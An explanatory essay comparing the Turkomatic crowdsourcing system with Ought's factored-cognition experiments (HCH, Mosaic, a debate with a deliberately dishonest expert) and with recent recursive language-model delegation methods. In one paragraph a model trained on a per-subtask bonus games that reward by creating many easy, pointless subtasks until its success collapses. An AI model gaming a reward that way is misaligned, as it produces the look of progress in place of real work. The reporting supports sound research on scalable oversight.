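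One participant described opening a ten-page document of earlier attempts with no clear next step, and sometimes spending the whole ten-minute turn reading. The most productive turns began with a specific request. In one problem about prime numbers, the request was for a fast way to check whether a number is prime, which the participant could write in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem. Turkomatic needed subtasks like this one, which a stranger could complete from the description alone.

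Players had to learn to write such requests. Ought found that they usually needed several turns to stop trying to make as much progress as possible and start preparing the problem for the next person. Players also varied widely in skill, and some could not have solved the problems alone. Goldhaber said the experiment supported few conclusions about factored cognition, because the problems, the teams or the software could have caused the failures.

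### Judging answers instead of producing them

In March 2019, Ought stopped asking participants to produce answers and instead asked them to judge other people's. *What we do and why* (2019) gives three reasons for the change. Any interesting task had turned out to require an extremely large tree of subtasks. Checking an answer is also often easier than finding one, as in Sudoku. And if experts or AI systems can already produce good answers, people only need a way to tell which answers to trust.

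In the new experiments, a judge had to decide what the author of a music review thought of an album, but could read no more than 650 characters, or a little over 100 words. Two experts who had read the whole review each gave an answer. One was honest, while the other tried to make the judge accept a wrong answer. Neither could invent quotations. The judge could ask up to six questions, which both experts answered. For each question, a different judge then decided which expert to believe and could ask further questions. The recursion stopped when a judge chose an answer without asking anything.

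Judges therefore did much the same job as Turkomatic's workers, since they decided whether to divide a question and wrote the subquestions. Their trees also grew unmanageable. One ran for more than two months without reaching an answer, with 22 people working on 195 assignments for 42 subquestions. The limit on reading kept each step small but did not limit the number of steps. In Mosaic's earlier design, a question could have a fixed amount of time, and any time given to a subquestion was subtracted from it, so the total work could not exceed that amount.

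If a judge asks six questions and each leads to six more, a tree with three levels below the original question contains 259 questions, too many to work through. Ought therefore had the two experts agree on one branch to explore and accept each other's answers everywhere else. Four judges could then settle the original question, provided that the experts picked a branch that mattered.

Ought had hoped participants would discover good ways to divide questions if given rules and feedback. Some useful tactics appeared, but most were specific to the game or to music reviews. Ought concluded that a few people, preferably with some knowledge of probability and logic, needed to work on strategies full time. From then on, its employees would devise strategies for participants to carry out. Ought had not yet shown that judges could reliably pick the honest answer.

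This is the Ought finding most relevant to Turkomatic. The participants had far more practice than workers earning 20 cents and understood the purpose better, yet they did not develop a general method for dividing questions.

### One step of an argument at a time

Ought's next experiment, reported in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), tested whether people who each saw one step of an argument could together tell whether its conclusion was true. The experiment had no recursion for participants to control. Two experts, both Ought employees, prepared each argument. One read a Roger Ebert film review and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false. This expert then supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with quotations. The other expert added quotations meant to refute each step.

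Judges saw neither the review nor the rest of the argument. Some saw a subclaim with quotations for and against it, and estimated how likely it was to be true. Others assumed that the subclaims were true and estimated how likely the main claim was to be true. Most steps allowed up to 200 characters of evidence on each side, or about 35 words. At least four people judged each step, and a claim counted as true only if every step passed.

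Ought compared these arguments with shorter ones, in which quotations supported the claim directly, and with the claim alone. It collected 2,722 judgements.

| What the argument contained | Claims | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 51 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| Claim and quotations | 51 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Claim, subclaims and quotations | 49 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

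Rejecting every claim would have given an accuracy of 51%. The full arguments were more accurate and let through only one false claim, but more than half of the true claims also failed. Ought accepted those failures because it cared most about keeping out false claims.

The figures overstate the method's accuracy because Ought chose the rule for combining judgements after seeing the data, and made this choice separately for each kind of argument. Judges who saw only the claim had no basis for judging it, yet they still appear to have scored above 51%. Under another rule Ought tried for the full arguments, accuracy was 59%, and only 60% of the accepted claims were true. The results also did not show whether subclaims helped, since 69% is barely higher than 65%, and some judges of the longer arguments had more text to read.

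More encouragingly, judges found very weak steps mainly in arguments for false claims. Nine of those 25 arguments had a step for which at least a quarter of the judgements were below 25%, or close to it, compared with one of the 24 arguments for true claims. A difference that large would occur by chance about one time in 100, though here too Ought chose the cut-off itself.

The mistakes show what a person misses by seeing so little of a review. One false claim, that a film featured high-school activists, sounded convincing because the supporting quotations called them "kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, and one character had a college degree, but the evidence was scattered through the review and would not fit into a short quotation.

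Dividing the argument also gave judges more chances to reject true claims. If judges wrongly reject one sound step in ten, they will accept a claim that depends on four sound steps only 66% of the time. But some of the steps were unsound. Of the 12 wrongly rejected true claims that Ought studied, eight were rejected partly because of mistakes by the experts who wrote the arguments. Even people who had read the whole text and understood the experiment found it hard to write good steps for others to judge.

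Ought concluded that its method could identify some invalid arguments but was brittle, because judges disagreed so much. It hoped that deeper trees and better instructions would help.

### What Ought did next

Ought had stopped these experiments by the end of 2019. It turned to Elicit, a tool that helped people make forecasts and was meant to automate more of their reasoning over time. In a later comment on Evans's *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (2020), the researcher Wei Dai called the results inconclusive and asked whether the further experiments had taken place.

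Ought kept the idea of dividing work into visible steps. Stuhlmüller and his colleague Jungwon Byun published the essay "Supervise Process, not Outcomes" in April 2022, according to a LessWrong page on Ought. They later presented a program for linking calls to language models, and work on dividing up the evaluation of medical and other randomised trials, according to Stuhlmüller's comments on the Alignment Forum. Language models did the steps that participants had done in Mosaic, so Ought never ran the larger human experiments that might have settled the question.

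### Is Turkomatic the closest crowd system?

Ought's reports of December 2018, October 2019 and January 2020 do not mention Turkomatic. Goldhaber and Evans call crowdsourcing "superficially similar" to factored cognition but consider it a useful source of evidence. The case that Turkomatic is the nearest relative of Ought's experiments therefore has to rest on how the systems worked.

| Property | HCH | Mosaic sessions of 2018 | Turkomatic |
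|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides to split | Whoever gets the question | Whoever gets the question | One worker judges the price, others divide |
| Depth | No limit | As deep as time allows | No limit |
| What each person sees | One question and the answers they ask for | One workspace | Their task and the whole plan |
| Who combines the answers | The person who asked | Someone in the question's workspace | Usually a new worker |
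| People | Copies of one person | Volunteers who knew the research | Strangers paid by the piece |
| Limit on each step | Varies | Usually 90 seconds | A fixed price |
| Checking | None in the definition | Discussion during sessions | Votes |
| Purpose | To define good judgement | To test decomposition | To finish a requester's job |

In Turkomatic and HCH, unlike in most other crowd systems, the people doing the work decide whether to split it, and the same procedure applies again to every part. Turkomatic was also general-purpose. 1cademy's *Crowdsourcing Workflows*, a set of study notes on the 2012 paper, lists requests for essays, factual lists, travel plans, Java programs and multimedia. According to the notes, workers had 20 minutes per HIT, far longer than Mosaic's 90 seconds and twice as long as a turn in Relay.

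The biggest difference from Turkomatic is that Ought hid the overall plan from participants to see whether they could manage without it. Turkomatic's designers showed workers the whole plan because they wanted the job to succeed. A Turkomatic success would therefore have been weak evidence for factored cognition, because workers might have relied on the plan. Its failures are harder to dismiss on these grounds, since workers went wrong even with more context than Ought wanted to allow.

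TurkSort comes closer to HCH on isolation, since its workers could sort one list without knowing about the others, and it is the better model of a working tree. But its workers applied a known method, whereas HCH needs people to figure out how to divide a question that nobody has divided before. Turkomatic is the better test of whether people can design a tree.

CrowdForge's workers were also isolated, since a person looking for a fact about New York needed only the heading. Unlike Ought's experiments, CrowdForge compared its results with those of individuals paid to do the same job. But it fixed the number of levels and told workers what to do with each part. It resembles HCH less than it resembles Ought's later plan, in which employees devised the strategy and participants followed it.

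Relay's closest match is Zhang's 8-puzzle experiment, not Turkomatic, because in both Relay and the 8-puzzle experiment people worked one after another and left messages for the next person. The 8-puzzle messages were short, but Relay's notes could take a whole turn to read.

Turkomatic is thus the closest crowd system to HCH and to Ought's question-answering sessions in terms of who divides the work, but it is a poor substitute for an experiment on isolation.

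### What crowd failures imply for factored cognition

William Saunders, who joined Ought as a research intern in 2019, argued that year that comparing HCH to Mechanical Turk only partly explains why HCH might be safe. In this comparison, a worker receives a question, thinks for a short time, and either answers it or asks other workers for help. People might trust the system because the worker means well and reasons like a human being. Saunders thought these qualities were not enough to make a very large system safe, because many well-meaning workers could still hand control to an unsafe process by accident.

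He described two other setups. In one, a team of safety researchers writes a table of 100 million possible questions, with the subquestions for each and simple code to combine the answers. Once the table is complete, the system needs no human judgement. In the other, the team writes a manual on how to divide questions, tests it on many people, and trains Bob to follow it. The reason to trust the system then comes mostly from the team's preparation, not from Bob.

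Saunders was writing about safety, while Turkomatic's failures were about getting work done, but his distinction also limits what can be concluded from those failures. Turkomatic's workers had short instructions and no training, so their results are weak evidence of how people with a tested manual would do. The closest Turkomatic came to such a manual was letting a requester who doubted the crowd write the first decomposition, an option that 1cademy also describes. That decomposition helps with one job, whereas a manual would have to work for questions its writers had never seen.

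A critic replied that using the manual loses much of what made HCH attractive. The original hope was that ordinary human reasoning would cope with problems nobody had foreseen. If Bob only follows rules, the researchers have to foresee the problems themselves. Saunders partly agreed, but noted that a person with a manual, unlike a table, can still notice a typo in a question, for example, and answer it sensibly.

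Other critics attribute the trouble in crowd work to dividing thought among people, whoever they are. They compare HCH to an endless bureaucracy, where honest and helpful officials can still overlook what the public needs. Engineers on a team spend much of their time explaining things to each other, because a problem in one part may have its best solution in another. Similarly, a person who sees only the question about track repairs cannot suggest that the town run buses instead. Mobi's designers made a similar argument about itineraries.

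Turkomatic's list of IKEA chairs fits this reading well. According to the 1cademy notes, the request for department chairs asked for the heads of the top 20 computer science programmes in the United States. Nobody could read that as a request for furniture. If the failed run used this wording, the meaning was lost between the request and the last worker. Low pay may explain why workers did not check the original request, but it did not make the subtask ambiguous.

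Ought's results make it harder to blame the problems of worker-led decomposition only on low-paid, careless workers. Its participants were skilled and interested, yet the Mosaic groups took about 12 times as long as one person, and a program still contained a one-line mistake after 41 Relay players had worked on it in turn. Kulkarni and colleagues' experienced students finished three Turkomatic jobs with a single intervention. They could see the whole plan, and five people could each do several parts. The tasks were too different for a firm conclusion, but the contrast suggests that context mattered at least as much as ability.

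Defenders of HCH can reasonably reply that a twelvefold increase in labour, though too expensive for a requester, may be acceptable if AI models do the work cheaply. Good instructions are also more valuable when a system can reuse them. In one of Ought's tests, the programmer Derek Elkins worked through two tiny expressions in the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language, and software could then repeat the recorded steps to evaluate any other expression. Two examples were enough because the language has a few exact rules, but Ought found nothing comparable for reading a film review.

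Copies of one person would also misunderstand each other less than strangers do, and could agree on conventions once for the whole tree. But they would share blind spots, so asking three copies would catch fewer mistakes than asking three different people. Extra copies also wouldn't make up for information that never reached them. If a subquestion mentions only "chairs", a thousand careful readers can make the same reasonable but wrong guess, and probably only someone who can still see the original request will find the error.

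## Language models in the workers' role

By 2025, researchers were giving language models the whole job that Turkomatic gave to people. Models aren't paid per task and can't leave for a better one. If they make the same mistakes as Turkomatic's workers, low pay can't be the only cause.

### A manager with a few workers

Hernández-Gutiérrez, Nikitin and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning*, describe RDD, a method that follows almost the same loop as Turkomatic. In the prompt, they tell the model that it manages a fixed number of workers. If one worker could solve the problem, the model has to reply "This is a unit problem". Otherwise it lists at most as many subproblems as it has workers. The workers are further calls to the same model, and each call begins with the same choice.

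| Step | Turkomatic | RDD |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether to split | A worker judges whether the task is worth a fixed price | The model judges whether one worker could solve it |
| Divide | Other workers write subtasks | The model writes subproblems in the same reply |
| Order the parts | Workers mark them as parallel or serial | The model marks which answers each part needs |
| Solve | Workers answer for the fixed price | The model answers in a separate call |
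| Merge | Workers combine the answers | The model combines the answers and may correct them |
| Check | Workers vote on several versions | No separate check |

RDD orders subproblems more precisely than Turkomatic does. The model gives each subproblem a label, such as P-1, and can put that label in another subproblem where the answer should go. In the railway essay, the verdict subproblem could include the labels for the cost and passenger estimates, and the passenger estimate could still be done before the cost estimate was finished.

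Turkomatic's workers could see the whole plan, however, whereas a model working on an RDD subproblem sees only that subproblem, much like a participant in Ought's Mosaic. RDD's prompt therefore includes a warning to copy all the necessary data and instructions into each subproblem.

### Accuracy and cost on word lists

Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues tested RDD with Llama 3 70B, which Meta released in 2024. In one task, the model had to pick out the letter at a given position in every word of a list and write the letters in order. The researchers gave it 100 lists of each length. The prompt included worked examples of the same task in one version of the test and only examples of different tasks in the other.

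| Words in the list | Correct with examples of the same task | Correct with general examples |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 98% | 93% |
| 10 | 91% | 85% |
| 20 | 85% | 71% |
| 50 | 80% | 42% |
| 70 | 84% | 28% |
| 90 | 45% | 11% |

The examples don't explain the whole gap, because the researchers also changed the wording of the task and how the model solved unit problems.

For comparison, the same model worked through each undivided list step by step, made several attempts and chose the most consistent answer. With general examples, this baseline did better on short lists, but RDD overtook it between 10 and 20 words. With examples of the same task, RDD overtook the strongest baseline between 20 and 50 words. In another task, the model had to replace each word with its length and reverse the order, and the crossover came between five and seven words.

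Splitting therefore hurt results on short lists, although the comparison was uneven. On five-word lists with general examples, the baseline used about four and a half times as much computing as RDD by the researchers' measure, so its extra attempts may account for some of its lead. On 90-word lists, it used nearly twice as much computing and took 21.3 hours to finish the 100 lists, compared with 5.8 hours for RDD.

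But RDD got only 11% of those 90-word lists right. The model divided every list correctly, solved 90% of the unit problems and got 81% of the merges right. At those rates, a tree with eight unit problems and seven merges would be entirely correct about 10% of the time if mistakes were independent.

### When splitting can help

Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues also worked out when splitting can beat a direct attempt. If every step has to succeed, the chances multiply:

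```
P(success) = P(good split) × P(good merge) × P(solving every subproblem)
```

The product can't be higher than any of its factors, so splitting can help only if the chance of both dividing and merging well is higher than the chance of solving the whole task directly. Suppose a writer produces a good railway essay 80% of the time. If workers divide it well 90% of the time and merge it well 85% of the time, they would produce a good essay only 76.5% of the time, even if every section were perfect.

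Each subproblem must also be easier than the original task, so a subtask that only restates it fails this condition.

Both conditions assume that nobody repairs a mistake later. RDD gives the merging model the original problem and permission to correct the answers to the subproblems. Sometimes a subproblem arrived without its data, as in "Reverse the following list:" with no list after it. The merging model could then ignore the useless answer and solve the original problem itself. This can work for a short list, but not when the original problem is too large to solve in one go.

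### Going deeper

Word lists are more like TurkSort's tiles than like an essay, because each part has a right answer. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) tried recursion on a wider range of tasks. (Alex Zhang is not the Haoqi Zhang who worked on TurkSort and Mobi.) The researchers stored a long text as a variable in a programming environment, where the model could write code to search the text, split it and call other models on the pieces.

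The researchers varied how many levels of calls they allowed. At depth 0, the model could write code but not call other models. At depth 1, the models it called had to answer directly. At depths 2 and 3, those models could divide their own pieces, as Turkomatic's workers could. The scores below are out of 100.

| Task | Model | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying and counting questions | GPT-5 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 56.5 | 58.0 |
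| | Qwen3-Coder | 43.5 | 48.0 | 26.0 | 32.0 |
| Finding all matching pairs of users | GPT-5 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 65.5 | 76.0 |
| | Qwen3-Coder | 17.3 | 23.1 | 19.0 | 21.1 |
| Research across 1,000 documents | GPT-5 | 88.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
| | Qwen3-Coder | 46.0 | 44.7 | 68.0 | 68.7 |
| Questions about computer code | GPT-5 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 66.0 | 58.0 |
| | Qwen3-Coder | 66.0 | 56.0 | 54.0 | 44.0 |

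Depth helped GPT-5 most with matching pairs. Between depths 1 and 3, its score rose from 58 to 76 and the average cost per question rose only from $0.33 to $0.39, but the test had only 20 questions. For Qwen3-Coder, depth often added cost without improving the score. On questions about code, its average cost rose from $0.18 without calls to $1.65 at depth 3, while its score fell by a third. Alex Zhang and colleagues attribute such falls to Qwen3-Coder's frequent programming errors, which recurred in the models it called.

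Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, repeated two of the tests with other models and also found that depth 2 was no better than depth 1, and usually worse. DeepSeek v3.2 found a phrase hidden in a long text every time without recursion, 85% of the time at depth 1 and 70% at depth 2. The average time rose from 3.6 seconds to 344.5. Each condition had 20 questions, so depths 1 and 2 differ by only three answers, and the drop from perfect accuracy is better supported than the difference between the two depths.

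### Rewarding a model for delegating

The models in these experiments had little or no practice at dividing work. In *Recursive Agent Optimization*, Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) trained models to do this, rewarding them for both successful answers and successful subtasks. One test was a crafting game in which making an item could require making several others first. A small model trained to delegate completed 88% of the hard tasks, while the same model trained to work alone completed 20%. On hard tasks that both completed, delegating took almost three times as many steps but less than half the time, because many subtasks could run at once.

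This shortcut wasn't possible in web research, because most searches depended on an earlier answer. The delegating model answered 40% of 50 questions, and the single model answered 24%. But on the questions both got right, delegating took about 18 times as long.

Gandhi and colleagues tried two bonuses for delegation, one based on the share of subtasks that succeeded and the other on the number that succeeded. When they rewarded the number, the model created more and more easy, pointless subtasks, and its success rate eventually collapsed. Turkomatic's voters tended to prefer more detailed plans, which may have given workers a similar incentive to add subtasks.

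A model can also learn to write success criteria for the subtasks it delegates. In *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026) had a small model write weighted criteria for each subtask before delegating it, and tested the model on a text game that requires coordination between several agents. Giving the untrained model the option to delegate raised its success rate from 13.0% to 16.8%. Gandhi and colleagues' training method reached 51.9%, and adding criteria from a model that had not been trained to write them made no improvement (51.1%). When Lyu and colleagues also trained the model to write criteria that matched real success, the rate rose to 60.3%. A further reward for useful splits raised it to 65.1%. A Turkomatic worker could have attached similar criteria to a subtask, but these results suggest that writing good ones takes practice.

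### Turkomatic's failures in language models

Language models over-split tasks in almost the same way as crowd workers. In one example, Qwen3-Coder was asked which of two kinds of question was more common in a list of 3,182. It wrote a program that made a separate model call for every line, although it could have classified the questions in batches. Alex Zhang and colleagues had already added a sentence to its prompt warning against too many calls, because without it the model made thousands of them for basic tasks. GPT-5 typically made about ten calls.

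A depth limit wouldn't have prevented this, since all the calls could be on one level. RDD's cap on workers limits the width of each split. Turkomatic had neither limit. Together, the two limits bound the size of the whole tree, so three workers and four levels of splitting can produce at most 81 leaves.

Restated tasks are harder to catch. RDD's prompt often calls for the model to repeat the original instruction word for word, but with only part of the data, so the work still shrinks. Software could check this by counting the words in each list, but it can't count how much of an essay remains to be written. *LCM* (2026) describes a coding tool that guards against infinite recursion by asking an agent handing over a single task to list both the work it is delegating and the work it is keeping. An agent with nothing to keep is only passing on its own job. The guard doesn't apply when an agent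 creates several parallel tasks, so an agent could probably still pass on a restated task by adding a trivial one, such as "check the spelling".

Models also lost context, much as happened with the IKEA chairs. In one of Wang's tests, DeepSeek had to find "magic numbers" hidden in a text. At depth 2, it answered with 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126, which are magic numbers in nuclear physics. The question was garbled, which may have contributed to the mistake, but the same model had answered all 20 questions correctly without recursion.

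Information can also be lost when results are passed back up the tree. In *Lost in Delegation* (2026), agents working alone correctly answered about 73% of questions after a website refused them access. When one agent delegated the search to another and saw only the second agent's final report, accuracy on such questions was 52% to 54%.

Merging failed even when the model already had the pieces. In the matching-pairs test, Qwen3-Coder once built what appeared to be the correct list and stored it in a variable. It then rebuilt the list five times and finally typed out a wrong answer without using the stored one. Shared storage can prevent copying errors only if the model uses what it stored.

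### How much low pay explains

Starvation is the failure most clearly due to the market, since workers may ignore a subtask that pays only five cents. Language models avoid this problem because software can call them as often as its owner will pay, but they can still run out of time or steps.

Language models also over-split tasks, lost context and merged results badly, so these failures can occur without low pay. This makes it more likely that some of Turkomatic's problems came from the way it divided work, but it doesn't prove it, because the same failure can have different causes. For example, a worker may skip the original request to save time, while a model may read it and still be misled by the wording.

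Recursion doesn't always cause these failures. GPT-5 and Qwen3-Coder used nearly the same system, yet on matching pairs greater depth helped one and slightly hurt the other. In Turkomatic's trials, the experienced students did much better than the Mechanical Turk workers. In both cases, the ability of whoever divided the task seems to have mattered, although the students had other advantages.

Whether splitting helps also depends on the type of task. In *When to Use Subagents*, Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models with one level of delegation. With GPT-5.6 Luna, a single agent completed 77.1% of a set of command-line tasks, while three general methods of splitting completed 69.1% to 73.1%. On everyday assignments, the same methods scored slightly or clearly higher than the single agent. They also tried deeper recursion and found that it didn't reliably help. Their explanation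 is that splitting works when there are few connections between parts, which is close to what Mobi's designers had said about itineraries.

The successful experiments mostly used tasks whose answers software could check, and the training methods depended on such checks. None of the experiments involved writing an essay or planning a road trip, and it is still unclear how well models would write and merge subtasks for the jobs that Turkomatic's workers found hardest.

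### Crowd workers with language models

Repeating Turkomatic with people would help to answer that question, but a researcher could no longer assume that the people were writing their own plans. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a study from the Swiss university EPFL, Mechanical Turk workers summarised 16 abstracts of medical papers. The researchers used keystroke records and software trained to recognise machine-written text to estimate that workers had used language models for 33% to 46% of the summaries. The estimate covers only this writing task and doesn't measure the share of workers on the market who use language models.

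A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), estimated that the rate of model use was about 30% when workers received no instructions about it. Asking workers not to use models and making it harder to do so, for instance by disabling copy and paste, cut the rate by about half. Both figures date from the early months of widespread chatbot use and are weak evidence of the rate in 2026.

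Workers can easily use a chatbot to divide a task by pasting in the request and asking for a list of steps. The follow-up found that model-assisted answers were good but resembled one another, so three workers who consulted the same model might submit much the same plan, leaving voters with little choice. A requester who only wanted a finished essay might not mind, but a researcher would be measuring the model's skill at dividing tasks and crediting it to the crowd.

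Researchers could watch participants in a laboratory or record their screens. But people who know they are being watched may take more care than a stranger earning 20 cents, and Turkomatic had tested how such strangers behave. Even the milder measures had a drawback in the follow-up study, where workers who were asked not to use models left more of the essential information out of their summaries.
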